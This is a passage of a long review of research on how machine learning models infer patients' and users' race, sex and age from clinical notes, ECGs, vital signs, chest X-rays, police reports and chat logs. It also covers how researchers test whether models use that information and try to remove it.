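Some language models can guess race without special training. *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) asked three of them to identify patients' race from conversations about health. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Llama 3, and both did better than random guessing. Claude 3 declined to guess, so the test does not show whether it could. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found features inside Google's Gemma 2 that predict a patient's race when the model processes de-identified notes from the Boston hospital.

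### Police reports

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* measured how much information about race each stage of redaction removes, using 1,445 police reports from 36 US states. A language model, Grok 4.3, scored each of many kinds of clue in a report, such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing and ways of speaking, from 0 to 100 by how strongly it suggested that the arrested person was not White. A simple regression used these scores to predict the race recorded in the report. To imitate redaction, the researchers left out the scores for the kinds of clue it would remove.

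| Clues available to the regression | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.82 |
| Those left after the redaction that California requires | 0.70 |
| Those left after also removing locations, hairstyle, and hair and eye colour | 0.63 |
| Only the alleged offence, the county's population and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

These figures compare reports within the same county, since the prosecutor already knows the county. The redaction California requires removes about 40 percent of the signal above the 0.53 baseline. Also removing locations and more physical details eliminates 43 percent of the remaining signal. Some of the remaining clues are hard to remove without harming the case. For example, a victim's exact words may suggest somebody's race, but the prosecutor may need them to decide on a charge.

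The test assumes that redaction removes every clue of the chosen kinds. It could also underestimate the remaining signal, because the regression learned from far fewer documents than the nursing-note models. The researchers tried a second method on the unredacted reports, using numerical summaries of the whole text. Its AUC was only 0.67, even though many reports stated the person's race or name. The researchers concluded that they had too few reports for that method to learn much.

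### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict sex and age from these recordings. According to HealthDay (2019), they trained the networks on ten-second samples from 499,727 patients and tested them on another 275,056. The network for sex was right 90.4 percent of the time, and *Application of artificial intelligence to the electrocardiogram* gives its AUC as 0.97.

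Cardiologists already knew that sex and age affect an ECG, so the new finding was how accurately a neural network could infer them from one. Its age estimates were off by about seven years. Some of these errors may reflect the patient's health. DocWire News quotes the finding that people whose estimated age was at least seven years above their real age had more cardiovascular disease.

ECGs also contain information about race. A team led by Antonis Armoundas trained a network to tell Black people from White people by their ECGs, according to Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging AI to Detect ‘Hidden Signals’ in Electrocardiograms*. All the participants were healthy, so heart disease is an unlikely explanation. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, gives the AUC as 0.86. It also says the differences arise after birth, vary with socioeconomic status and mainly affect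 the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the heart's main pumping chambers activate.

If that is right, a network can recognise race from a person's heartbeat without detecting anything inherited. Sartor, Raimo and colleagues argue in *Race and Ethnicity in ECG-Based Arrhythmia Detection* that race stands in for a mixture of genetic, physical, environmental and social causes, which researchers should measure directly. Race is harder to infer from some heart tests than from others. Duffy and colleagues point out that standard heart ultrasound measurements hardly vary by race, and their models predicted race much less well than sex or age.

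A model can also work well for every racial group even though ECGs differ between groups. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* cites Noseworthy and colleagues' tests of a model that detects weak heart pumping. The paper concludes that developers should report results for each group, because differences in the recordings do not by themselves make a model biased.

### Vital signs and disease histories

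Even four routine vital signs carry some information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood-oxygen level from the first 24 hours of intensive care at hospitals across the United States. It compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The main model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC for distinguishing Hispanic patients from White patients was 0.67.

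Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects its readings, a problem that measuring oxygen through a tube in an artery avoids. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and fell to 0.60 when Velichkovska and colleagues replaced the oximeter readings with arterial ones. A large part of the apparent difference between patients here is therefore measurement error.

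The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Blood pressure from an arm cuff predicted race about as well as blood pressure from an artery (AUCs of 0.64 and 0.63). The number of times staff took each measurement gave an AUC of only 0.57, so unequal monitoring explains little. But arterial measurements alone still gave an AUC of 0.64, and the cause is unclear. Doctors may choose Black and White patients for arterial lines by different criteria.

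A signal of this strength is too weak to classify individuals reliably. Velichkovska and colleagues say their model correctly classified two in three patients when the groups were the same size. In a unit with few Black patients, most of the people it labelled as Black would belong to other groups. A treatment model that relies on such a signal will still treat the groups slightly differently on average.

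Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, estimated the race and ethnicity missing from anonymised medical records using patients' disease histories, which hospitals commonly store as billing codes. Neural networks did this better than four other methods, including logistic regression. The team considered such inference useful rather than harmful, because researchers who study disease often need to account for race.

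### When a model finds nothing

In *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported a negative result from three collections of intensive-care records. They wanted to describe patients in a form that prediction models could use at any hospital. One language model summarised 48 hours of a patient's measurements and treatments in words, and another turned the summary into a list of numbers. To check privacy, they trained probes, which are models used to test whether an attribute can be predicted from such a list.

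The probe for sex predicted the same sex for every patient. The probe for age made errors about as large as those from other ways of representing the records, or larger. Ji and colleagues found no evidence that their method reveals more about age or sex than the alternatives. They think sex is hard to infer from the summaries because the summaries focus on illness and treatment and rarely mention it.

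That may be true, but the probe also gave a constant answer for every other method, including plain tables of hourly measurements. Intensive-care tables usually include haemoglobin and creatinine, two blood tests whose results are higher in men on average, so a working probe should have been able to use them. Since the probe failed even on the original measurements, it may be faulty, and its failure on the summaries is weak evidence that they hide anything.

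A probe that gives everyone the same label can also still produce scores that carry useful information. Suppose a probe gives three men scores of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62 for being male, and three women scores of 0.64, 0.58 and 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels all six people male. Yet the man scores higher than the woman in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Ji and colleagues scored their classification tasks mainly by recall, precision and F1, which, unlike the AUC, depend on the cut-off.

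How well race can be inferred also depends on the method. Velichkovska and colleagues predicted race from the same vital signs with an AUC of 0.61 using logistic regression and 0.74 using a method that combines many decision trees. Anyone who tried only logistic regression would have greatly underestimated how much vital signs reveal about race.

If a probe can predict an attribute in new patients, the information must therefore be present, but failure shows only that one method did not find it in the available data. A failure is more convincing if the same probe works on data known to contain the attribute and if several other kinds of probe also fail. One result from Velichkovska and colleagues comes closer to this standard. Among patients with heart failure, four models predicted race with AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.57, although the best of them reached 0.71 among patients with sepsis. The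 heart failure results come from a subset of the 1,688 patients, so the models could have missed a modest signal.

### Chat logs

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested redaction outside medicine. They analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also answered a survey. The language model Llama 3.3 first removed every message in which it found an explicit statement of the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then guessed each user's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

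Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses by F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of the users labelled as women who really are women, and recall is the share of women whom the model labels correctly. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so F1 is low if either of them is low. The model's precision for women was 0.76 and its recall was 0.50, for an F1 of about 0.6. For men, F1 was 0.84. The weighted F1 averages these in proportion to the number of women and men, which gives 0.76.

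| | Always guessing the largest group | Model trained on simple features | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Llama was best at guessing the country, but the clues may have been obvious. The filter targeted statements about the person, so messages could still be in Portuguese, which suggested Brazil, or use local slang or mention local currencies. For age, Llama did barely better than the simpler model.

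Llama's errors fit the stereotypes that Zaman and Garimella found in its explanations, although those explanations may not describe how it reached its answers. The explanations cited technical questions as a sign that a user was male, young or Western, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. Llama recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91 percent of the time. Removing self-descriptions therefore protected users unevenly, because people who fitted the stereotypes were easy to classify. Many others got a false label, which an advertiser could still act on.

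Other online records are about as revealing. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had search and video histories. The weighted F1 for gender was 0.88 from ChatGPT histories and 0.90 from Google searches. The high share of men (174 of the 212 users) raises both scores, and a model that always guessed "man" would score about 0.74. YouTube searches were the best source for religion (0.83), and ChatGPT histories were the best for age and education.

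### Facebook likes and résumés

Such inferences do not require a language model. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. They condensed the likes into 100 numbers per person and fitted a simple regression for each trait. The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American users from White users, 0.93 for sex and 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men. Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the predictions relied mainly on likes for popular things such as singers and television programmes. Dwork and colleagues claim that deleting profile fields does not hide sexual orientation, and this study supports that claim more strongly than the MIT study of friendships does.

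Résumés can reveal an applicant's gender even without names. In 2021 Prasanna Parasurama and João Sedoc trained models to predict gender from about 709,000 résumés sent to technology firms, then removed more and more of the words that revealed it. This hid much of the information about gender, but beyond a certain point it also made software worse at screening the résumés, because some of those words also described applicants' experience.

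### Comparing the sources

The scores below are not a ranking, because accuracy and F1 depend on group sizes, telling two groups apart is easier than choosing among several, and the amount of training data varied widely between studies. For race, chest X-rays give an AUC of 0.97 and Facebook likes come close, while most of the medical and police records give AUCs between 0.70 and 0.86. Sex is easiest to infer from records that show its known effects on the body, such as ECGs, or that reveal it through ordinary grammar, such as clinical notes. Only Adam and colleagues also tested people on the same task.

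| Source | Data | What the researchers removed or left out | Attribute | Score | Human performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues | Nursing notes, Boston | Racial terms | Black or White | AUC 0.83 | 54% right (42 physicians, ten selected notes) |
| Adam and colleagues | Nursing notes, New York | Racial terms, area codes, place and hospital names | Black or White | AUC 0.78 | Not measured |
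| Jiang and colleagues | Hospital notes | HIPAA identifiers | Sex; borough | Over 99.7% right; AUC 0.78 | Not measured |
| *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* | Police reports | Race, skin colour and names (simulated) | White or not | AUC 0.70 | Not measured |
| Attia and colleagues | ECGs | Everything except the recording | Sex; age | AUC 0.97; error of about 7 years | Not measured |
| Mass General Brigham | ECGs of healthy people | Everything except the recording | Black or White | AUC 0.86 | Not measured |
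| Velichkovska and colleagues | Vital signs | All other data | Black or White | AUC 0.74 | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues | Summaries of intensive-care records | No specific deletion | Sex | Same answer for everyone | Not measured |
| Zaman and Garimella | ChatGPT histories | Messages with explicit self-descriptions | Age group; gender; country | F1 0.51; 0.76; 0.86 | Not measured |
| Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel | Facebook likes | All other profile data | African American or White; sex | AUC 0.95; 0.93 | Not measured |

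## Do models use the demographic information they contain?

A model may contain information about a patient's race without using it, and it may perform worse for some racial groups for reasons unrelated to that information. A model encodes an attribute if the attribute is present in its internal representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or text before its last layer makes a prediction. It uses the attribute if its output depends on that encoded information. A subgroup gap is a difference between groups in the model's accuracy or error rates.

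Each claim needs its own measurement. To measure encoding, researchers train a probe to predict the attribute from the model's internal representation. To measure use, they change how much information about the attribute the representation contains and check whether the disease predictions change. To measure a subgroup gap, they compare the model's results across groups, without looking inside the model.

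A model can encode group membership without using it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *u* and *v*. Having the disease adds 1 to both, while belonging to group B adds 1 to *u* and subtracts 1 from *v*. The difference *u* − *v* reveals everyone's group. But if the model diagnoses disease from the sum *u* + *v*, the effects of group membership cancel out, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

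A model can also use group membership without producing a gap between groups. In the earlier example of talented students, a model that used it could choose correctly in both groups. The blind rule could not use group membership and was still wrong about everyone in the minority, so a gap is not evidence enough that a model uses it.

### What a successful probe shows

Gichoya and colleagues had used a probe to predict race from models trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such models risk relying on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test on the same X-rays, but also applied it to networks that could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. These are the probe's AUCs for identifying each group in the Stanford collection, CheXpert:

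| Network that produced the representation | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not trained at all (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, yet a probe could predict race from its representation just as accurately as from those of the disease models. Even random calculations preserved some of the information. A probe can therefore succeed just because an X-ray contains information about race and most ways of processing the image keep some of it. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. If a good probe finds nothing, the model probably isn't using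 the attribute, but a positive result doesn't show whether it is.

They also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as a network trained only for disease. In its representation, the direction that best separated sick patients from healthy ones differed from the directions that best separated the sexes and the races, much like *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* in the example. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they could not rule it out. They judged the patterns partly by eye, and statistical tests showed that scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed differently for Black patients.

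### A simulation with biased treatment

As in the earlier lending example, race can help a model predict decisions that depended on race. Adam and colleagues simulated this with the redacted nursing notes from Boston. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly gave half of them an imaginary condition that made them eligible for a treatment. They then assigned the treatment to a larger share of the eligible White patients than of the eligible Black patients. With a 10-point bias, for example, 80 percent of eligible White patients and 70 percent of eligible Black patients received it.

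A logistic regression learned to predict the treatment from the condition and the words in the notes. With a 10-point bias in the training data, it was 3 points less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients. With a 30-point bias, the difference was nearly 10 points. Adam and colleagues averaged these results over 100 simulations. They suggest that the model reproduced only part of the bias because it could not identify race perfectly, as with the neighbourhood flag.

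This is good evidence that a model can use encoded race. The researchers assigned the condition at random, so the notes could help predict treatment only by revealing the patient's race. Real notes also contain medical reasons for treating one patient and not another, and a model might rely mainly on those, so the simulation doesn't show how much bias a hospital's own model would pass on. But the kind of bias it assumes is real. Adam and colleagues cite research that found Black patients about 30 percent less likely than White patients to be prescribed painkillers for acute pain in emergency care.

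### Stronger encoding and larger gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a relationship between encoding and gaps in models trained on real diagnoses. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined.

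The researchers measured encoding with a probe, and the gap as the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease, since a missed disease can delay treatment. Networks with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays without abnormalities, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

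Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic information as a shortcut, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but has no clinical basis. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that strengthens the encoding of demographic information could also widen the gap in some other way.

Some of the training methods were designed to correct such gaps, by giving disadvantaged groups more weight or by penalising the network for encoding the attribute. They worked well on other patients from the Boston collection. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Corrected networks could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, on the task of recognising X-rays without abnormalities, networks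 with smaller gaps tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates).

The corrections were less dependable when Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five outside collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate on the outside images, but networks that were fairer in Boston were not always fairer outside. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps outside. In another three, the relationship between the two gaps was positive but weak.

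A gap between groups can appear when a model is used at a new hospital, because the move can change its error rate more for one group than for another. One network, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without abnormalities, wrongly cleared almost the same share of sick women and sick men there. In Boston, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

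Yang and colleagues then compared several rules that a developer with data from only one hospital could use to choose a network, testing them across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led, on average, to smaller gaps in the outside collections than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the developer's own data. This suggests that encoding matters, perhaps because the relationship between race and disease differs between hospitals, so a network that relies on the relationship found in Boston makes mistakes elsewhere.

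### Changing the encoding on purpose

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested this more directly. They took a network that predicts disease and added a second output that predicts the patient's age, which let them reward or penalise the network for encoding age during training. They trained 125 versions, using five random starts at each of 25 strengths of reward or penalty, and checked whether the versions that encoded age more strongly were also less fair. If a network encodes age but does not use it to predict disease, changing how strongly it encodes age should have no consistent effect on fairness.

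For effusion, Brown and colleagues used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Patients with effusion were only about three years older on average than those without it, and the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness was weak, with a magnitude of 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when they dropped some of the training images to increase the age difference to 11 years. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant. These are the results one would expect from a test for shortcuts.

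The experiment also shows that how strongly a network encodes age is, by itself, a poor indicator of how much its performance varies with age. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose representations predicted age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6 percent per decade of age among networks trained on balanced data, and by 47 percent among those trained on the data with the 11-year difference.

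Results for other tasks were mixed. Among networks that detected enlarged hearts at Stanford, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair to Black or White patients (correlation 0.47). Some versions were fairer than the original network and just as accurate, so the network had not needed the racial information to reach that accuracy.

In a skin-disease model, by contrast, changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness for acne. The model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, and the patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the disparity, such as a condition looking different in some patients or the training data containing too few examples of them. The result was not far from significance (*p* = 0.07), so the model may still have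 used age as a weak shortcut.

### Removing the attribute's linear signal

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding, use and gaps in the same models. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The researchers froze six that had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR and trained simple linear classifiers on their representations to detect ten findings. They then tested whether the classifiers needed information about 24 patient attributes, including age, sex, race and 20 illnesses.

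Their method is called residualisation. It has four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted values, leaving only what the attribute does not predict.
3. Train a new classifier for the finding on what remains.
4. Compare its AUC with that of the original classifier.

For an attribute with two values, this amounts to removing the difference between the group averages. Suppose one number in the representation averages 0.3 for Black patients and 0.1 for White patients. The method subtracts 0.3 from each Black patient's number and 0.1 from each White patient's, so both averages become 0. Kim and colleagues used a slightly restrained form of regression, which makes little difference here. If the classifier had relied on that difference between the averages, its AUC should fall.

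| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict than sex or race and mattered much more. This makes medical sense because heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid buildup, which were among the findings the classifiers had to detect.

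Kim and colleagues found this pattern across all the attributes. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in the effect of removing that attribute. Adding how strongly the attribute was encoded explained less than one percentage point more. The result depends on the patients and findings studied. Removing race might have a larger effect at a hospital where race was more closely associated with a diagnosis.

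Residualisation removes only the linear signal. In the earlier example of two features that reveal the group only in combination, each feature has the same average in both groups, so it would remove nothing. Similarly, with the X-rays, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 after residualisation.

The simple classifiers could not use such complicated patterns, but a network that a hospital retrained for its own purposes might. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear removal method on five of the attributes. Sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth as large as the effect of heart failure.

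Removing race didn't reduce the racial gap either. Kim and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for White, Black, Asian and other patients and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The average difference was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, two conditions correlated with race, increased the difference to 0.079 because the classifiers lost useful medical information. DINOv2, one of the two models that depended most on race by this measure, had the smallest racial gap.

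### What a shared decision threshold does

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. To make a decision, a hospital must also choose a threshold, the score above which the model reports a finding. The same threshold usually applies to everybody, which can produce a gap between groups even when the model ranks patients equally well in each one.

Suppose three sick patients in group A score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Group B has six matching patients who each score 0.15 lower. The AUC is 0.89 in both groups, because a constant shift doesn't change the order of the patients. If the model flags scores of 0.5 or higher, it detects all three sick patients in A and falsely flags one healthy patient. In B, it detects only two of the three sick patients and flags no healthy ones.

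Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, found this pattern in most of the 117 chest X-ray models they tested. The models combined nine publicly available image networks with 13 findings, and each had one threshold, set to detect 80 percent of positive cases in a validation set. Race was recorded at two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford:

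| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

The false positive rate is the share of images without a finding that a model flags anyway. A low rate was not necessarily good for a group, because the models could also miss more of its real findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically flagged 13 percent of Hispanic patients' images without the finding and 28 percent of White patients'. They detected only 50 percent of real findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70 percent in White patients.

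Lotfinia and colleagues repeatedly resampled patients to calculate how large a difference between the highest and lowest group to expect from chance alone. This difference is always above zero in practice, even if a model works equally well for everyone, because each group's result is an estimate. For the AUC in Boston, the median difference expected from chance was 0.046, and the median observed was 0.060. Much of the racial gap that Kim and colleagues reported at the same hospital may therefore be random variation, which no removal method would be expected to eliminate.

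The study could have missed small differences between groups in how well the models ranked patients. In Boston, a difference in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before the correction for testing many models. Pooling the hospitals, on the other hand, overstated the differences between races. In a test on patients from all the hospitals together, 40 models had a significant race difference in AUC, although none did within either hospital. The racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so some of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals.

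Scores can shift between groups even when a model does not use race. If patients in one group are older or have more illnesses, even those without a particular finding may have X-rays that look less healthy. Glocker and colleagues tested this by resampling their test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. In the Stanford data before resampling, the model wrongly cleared 23 percent of Black patients with an abnormality and 20 percent of White patients with one. After resampling, the rate was 20 percent for both groups.

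This is evidence that the model did not use race in that task, because a model that adjusted its scores by race would still have done so in the resampled images. For effusion, however, a difference remained after resampling, with the model detecting 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients. Lotfinia and colleagues also found that differences in false positive rate persisted in 88 of their 117 models when they compared patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view.

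They repeated their tests with networks trained on racially balanced images and with one that had random weights. The differences in false positive rate were about as large, so the gap can appear without the network learning about race from unbalanced training images. The final classifier could still be using race, since Glocker and colleagues could recover it with a probe even from a network with random weights.

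### How far the findings agree

Kim and colleagues measured use of demographic information by the fall in overall AUC, while Yang and Brown measured unfairness by error rates at a threshold. A model's use of race can have a tiny effect on overall AUC and a noticeable effect on those error rates, so their results may be compatible even though they seem to contradict each other.

Suppose that 28 percent of group A and 22 percent of an equally large group B have a finding, and that the image evidence alone gives an AUC of 0.86 in each. A model that can distinguish the groups can improve its predictions by slightly raising A's scores and lowering B's to reflect these rates. If the scores follow normal distributions of equal width, this increases the overall AUC by only about 0.0014, roughly the effect Kim and colleagues found for race. But at a threshold that would otherwise give both groups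 a false positive rate of 20 percent, the rate becomes 23 percent for A and 17 percent for B, and the model detects 78 percent of cases in A and 71 percent in B.

The example shows that a fall of 0.0015 in AUC is too crude a measure to rule out a gap of several points in error rates, though it doesn't establish that the models in Kim and colleagues' study behaved this way. Kim and colleagues did report large racial differences in false positive rate, but they used the AUC to test whether removing race narrowed the gap.

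The training methods also differed. Kim and colleagues froze the foundation models and trained only a simple classifier, whereas Yang's and Brown's groups trained whole networks for each diagnosis, which gave the networks more opportunity to develop shortcuts. Even in networks trained this way, the use of demographic information seems to vary by task. Brown and colleagues found a shortcut through race for enlarged hearts but no significant shortcut through age for acne. A hospital therefore has to test its own model on its own patients, because a probe cannot show whether the model uses race, and another hospital's fairness results may not apply.

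### A gap caused by the choice of target

All these tests compare a model's predictions with the labels in the data, so they cannot detect unfairness in the labels themselves. This was the problem in a widely used American algorithm for allocating medical care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a programme that gave them extra help from nurses and doctors. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

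The algorithm excluded race, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past medical costs. Yet Black patients who scored at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which its developers treated as a measure of medical need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because access to care is unequal. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12 percent more. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate their need.

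Adam and colleagues cite this algorithm as an example of a model that inferred race from other data. It may have done so, but the gap could arise without that. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $7,000 because she struggles to get appointments. An algorithm that predicts past costs will continue will give the second patient a lower score without identifying her race. Hiding race more thoroughly would not solve this, because the algorithm would still predict cost instead of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

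They could detect the problem only because they had separate information about patients' health, including laboratory results. The X-ray studies mostly lack such a check. Their labels come from radiologists' reports, and Glocker and colleagues warn that systematic misdiagnosis of one group would affect the labels in a way resampling cannot correct. If radiologists had overlooked a disease more often in Black patients, a model that reproduced their reports perfectly would miss the same cases but show no gap in AUC or error rates.

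## Can demographic information be removed from data or models?

Researchers can reduce the demographic information in data and models, but they have rarely removed all of it without losing something useful. They can change the raw data, for example by redacting words or cropping an image. They can also change a model's internal representation so that it reveals less about a demographic attribute, or adjust the model's output so that groups receive each outcome at the same rate.

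### Distorting, cropping and repairing the data

Adam and colleagues deleted the words in nursing notes that were most predictive of race, but much of the racial signal remained. X-rays have no words to delete, so researchers have tried altering the whole image.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) used augmentation, which means training a model on randomly distorted copies of its images. They rotated chest X-rays from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40 percent of their size, and gave them a fisheye distortion. They then trained networks to recognise race, age and sex from the distorted images, and another to detect ten medical findings.

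| | AUC for the attribute, original images | AUC, distorted images | Difference in error rate between groups, ordinary training | Difference, training on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 5.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Age | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.58 to 0.84 | 20.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 | 2.7 points | 2.1 points |

Wang and colleagues report the changes in the last two columns as reductions of 5.45 percent for race, 13.94 percent for age and 22.22 percent for sex. These are relative figures, and the reduction for race is only 0.3 of a percentage point. That is much smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95 percent interval for the racial difference ran from 1 to 10 points before augmentation and from 0.7 to 9.7 points afterwards. Differences in AUC between age groups and between the sexes increased slightly.

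The result for sex also casts doubt on the explanation. The difference in error rates between the sexes fell the most in relative terms, yet the networks could recognise sex almost as well as before, so hiding sex probably wasn't what narrowed the gap. Augmentation also lowered the average AUC for medical findings from 0.744 to 0.724, and race remained easier to recognise than disease.

Augmentation hid more of the demographic information in brain scans, where the AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.86 to 0.56. In detecting Alzheimer's disease, the gap in error rates between age groups fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the sexes fell by 31 percent. However, that dataset had only 272 patients.

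Sutariya and Petersen compared three other changes to chest X-rays. Masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs, and CLAHE adjusts contrast separately in small tiles of the image. For each method, they trained diagnostic networks on Boston images and used a probe to measure how strongly the networks encoded race.

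| | AUC for race, Boston | AUC for race, Stanford | AUC for diagnosis, Boston | AUC for diagnosis, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping reduced racial encoding in the Stanford images with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference in the Boston images. At Stanford, about three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing remained. Sutariya and Petersen trained the probe to recognise race in Boston images and used the Stanford images only for testing. Its lower score at Stanford may be partly because what it learned from the Boston images worked less well there, and a probe trained on Stanford images might detect race more accurately.

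Gichoya and colleagues found that information about race is spread across the X-ray image, so a network trained to predict race could probably still do so from a cropped X-ray.

For data in tables, researchers can repair the distribution of each feature, as Feldman and colleagues did. Suppose three men have test scores of 50, 60 and 70, and three women have scores of 40, 50 and 60. The repair ranks people within their own group, then gives the man and the woman at each rank the same new score, such as the midpoint of their old ones. Both groups now have scores of 45, 55 and 65, so the score no longer reveals sex, and everybody keeps their rank within their group. But repairing one column at a time can miss features that identify the group only in combination, like the two in the earlier example.

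### Learned fair representations

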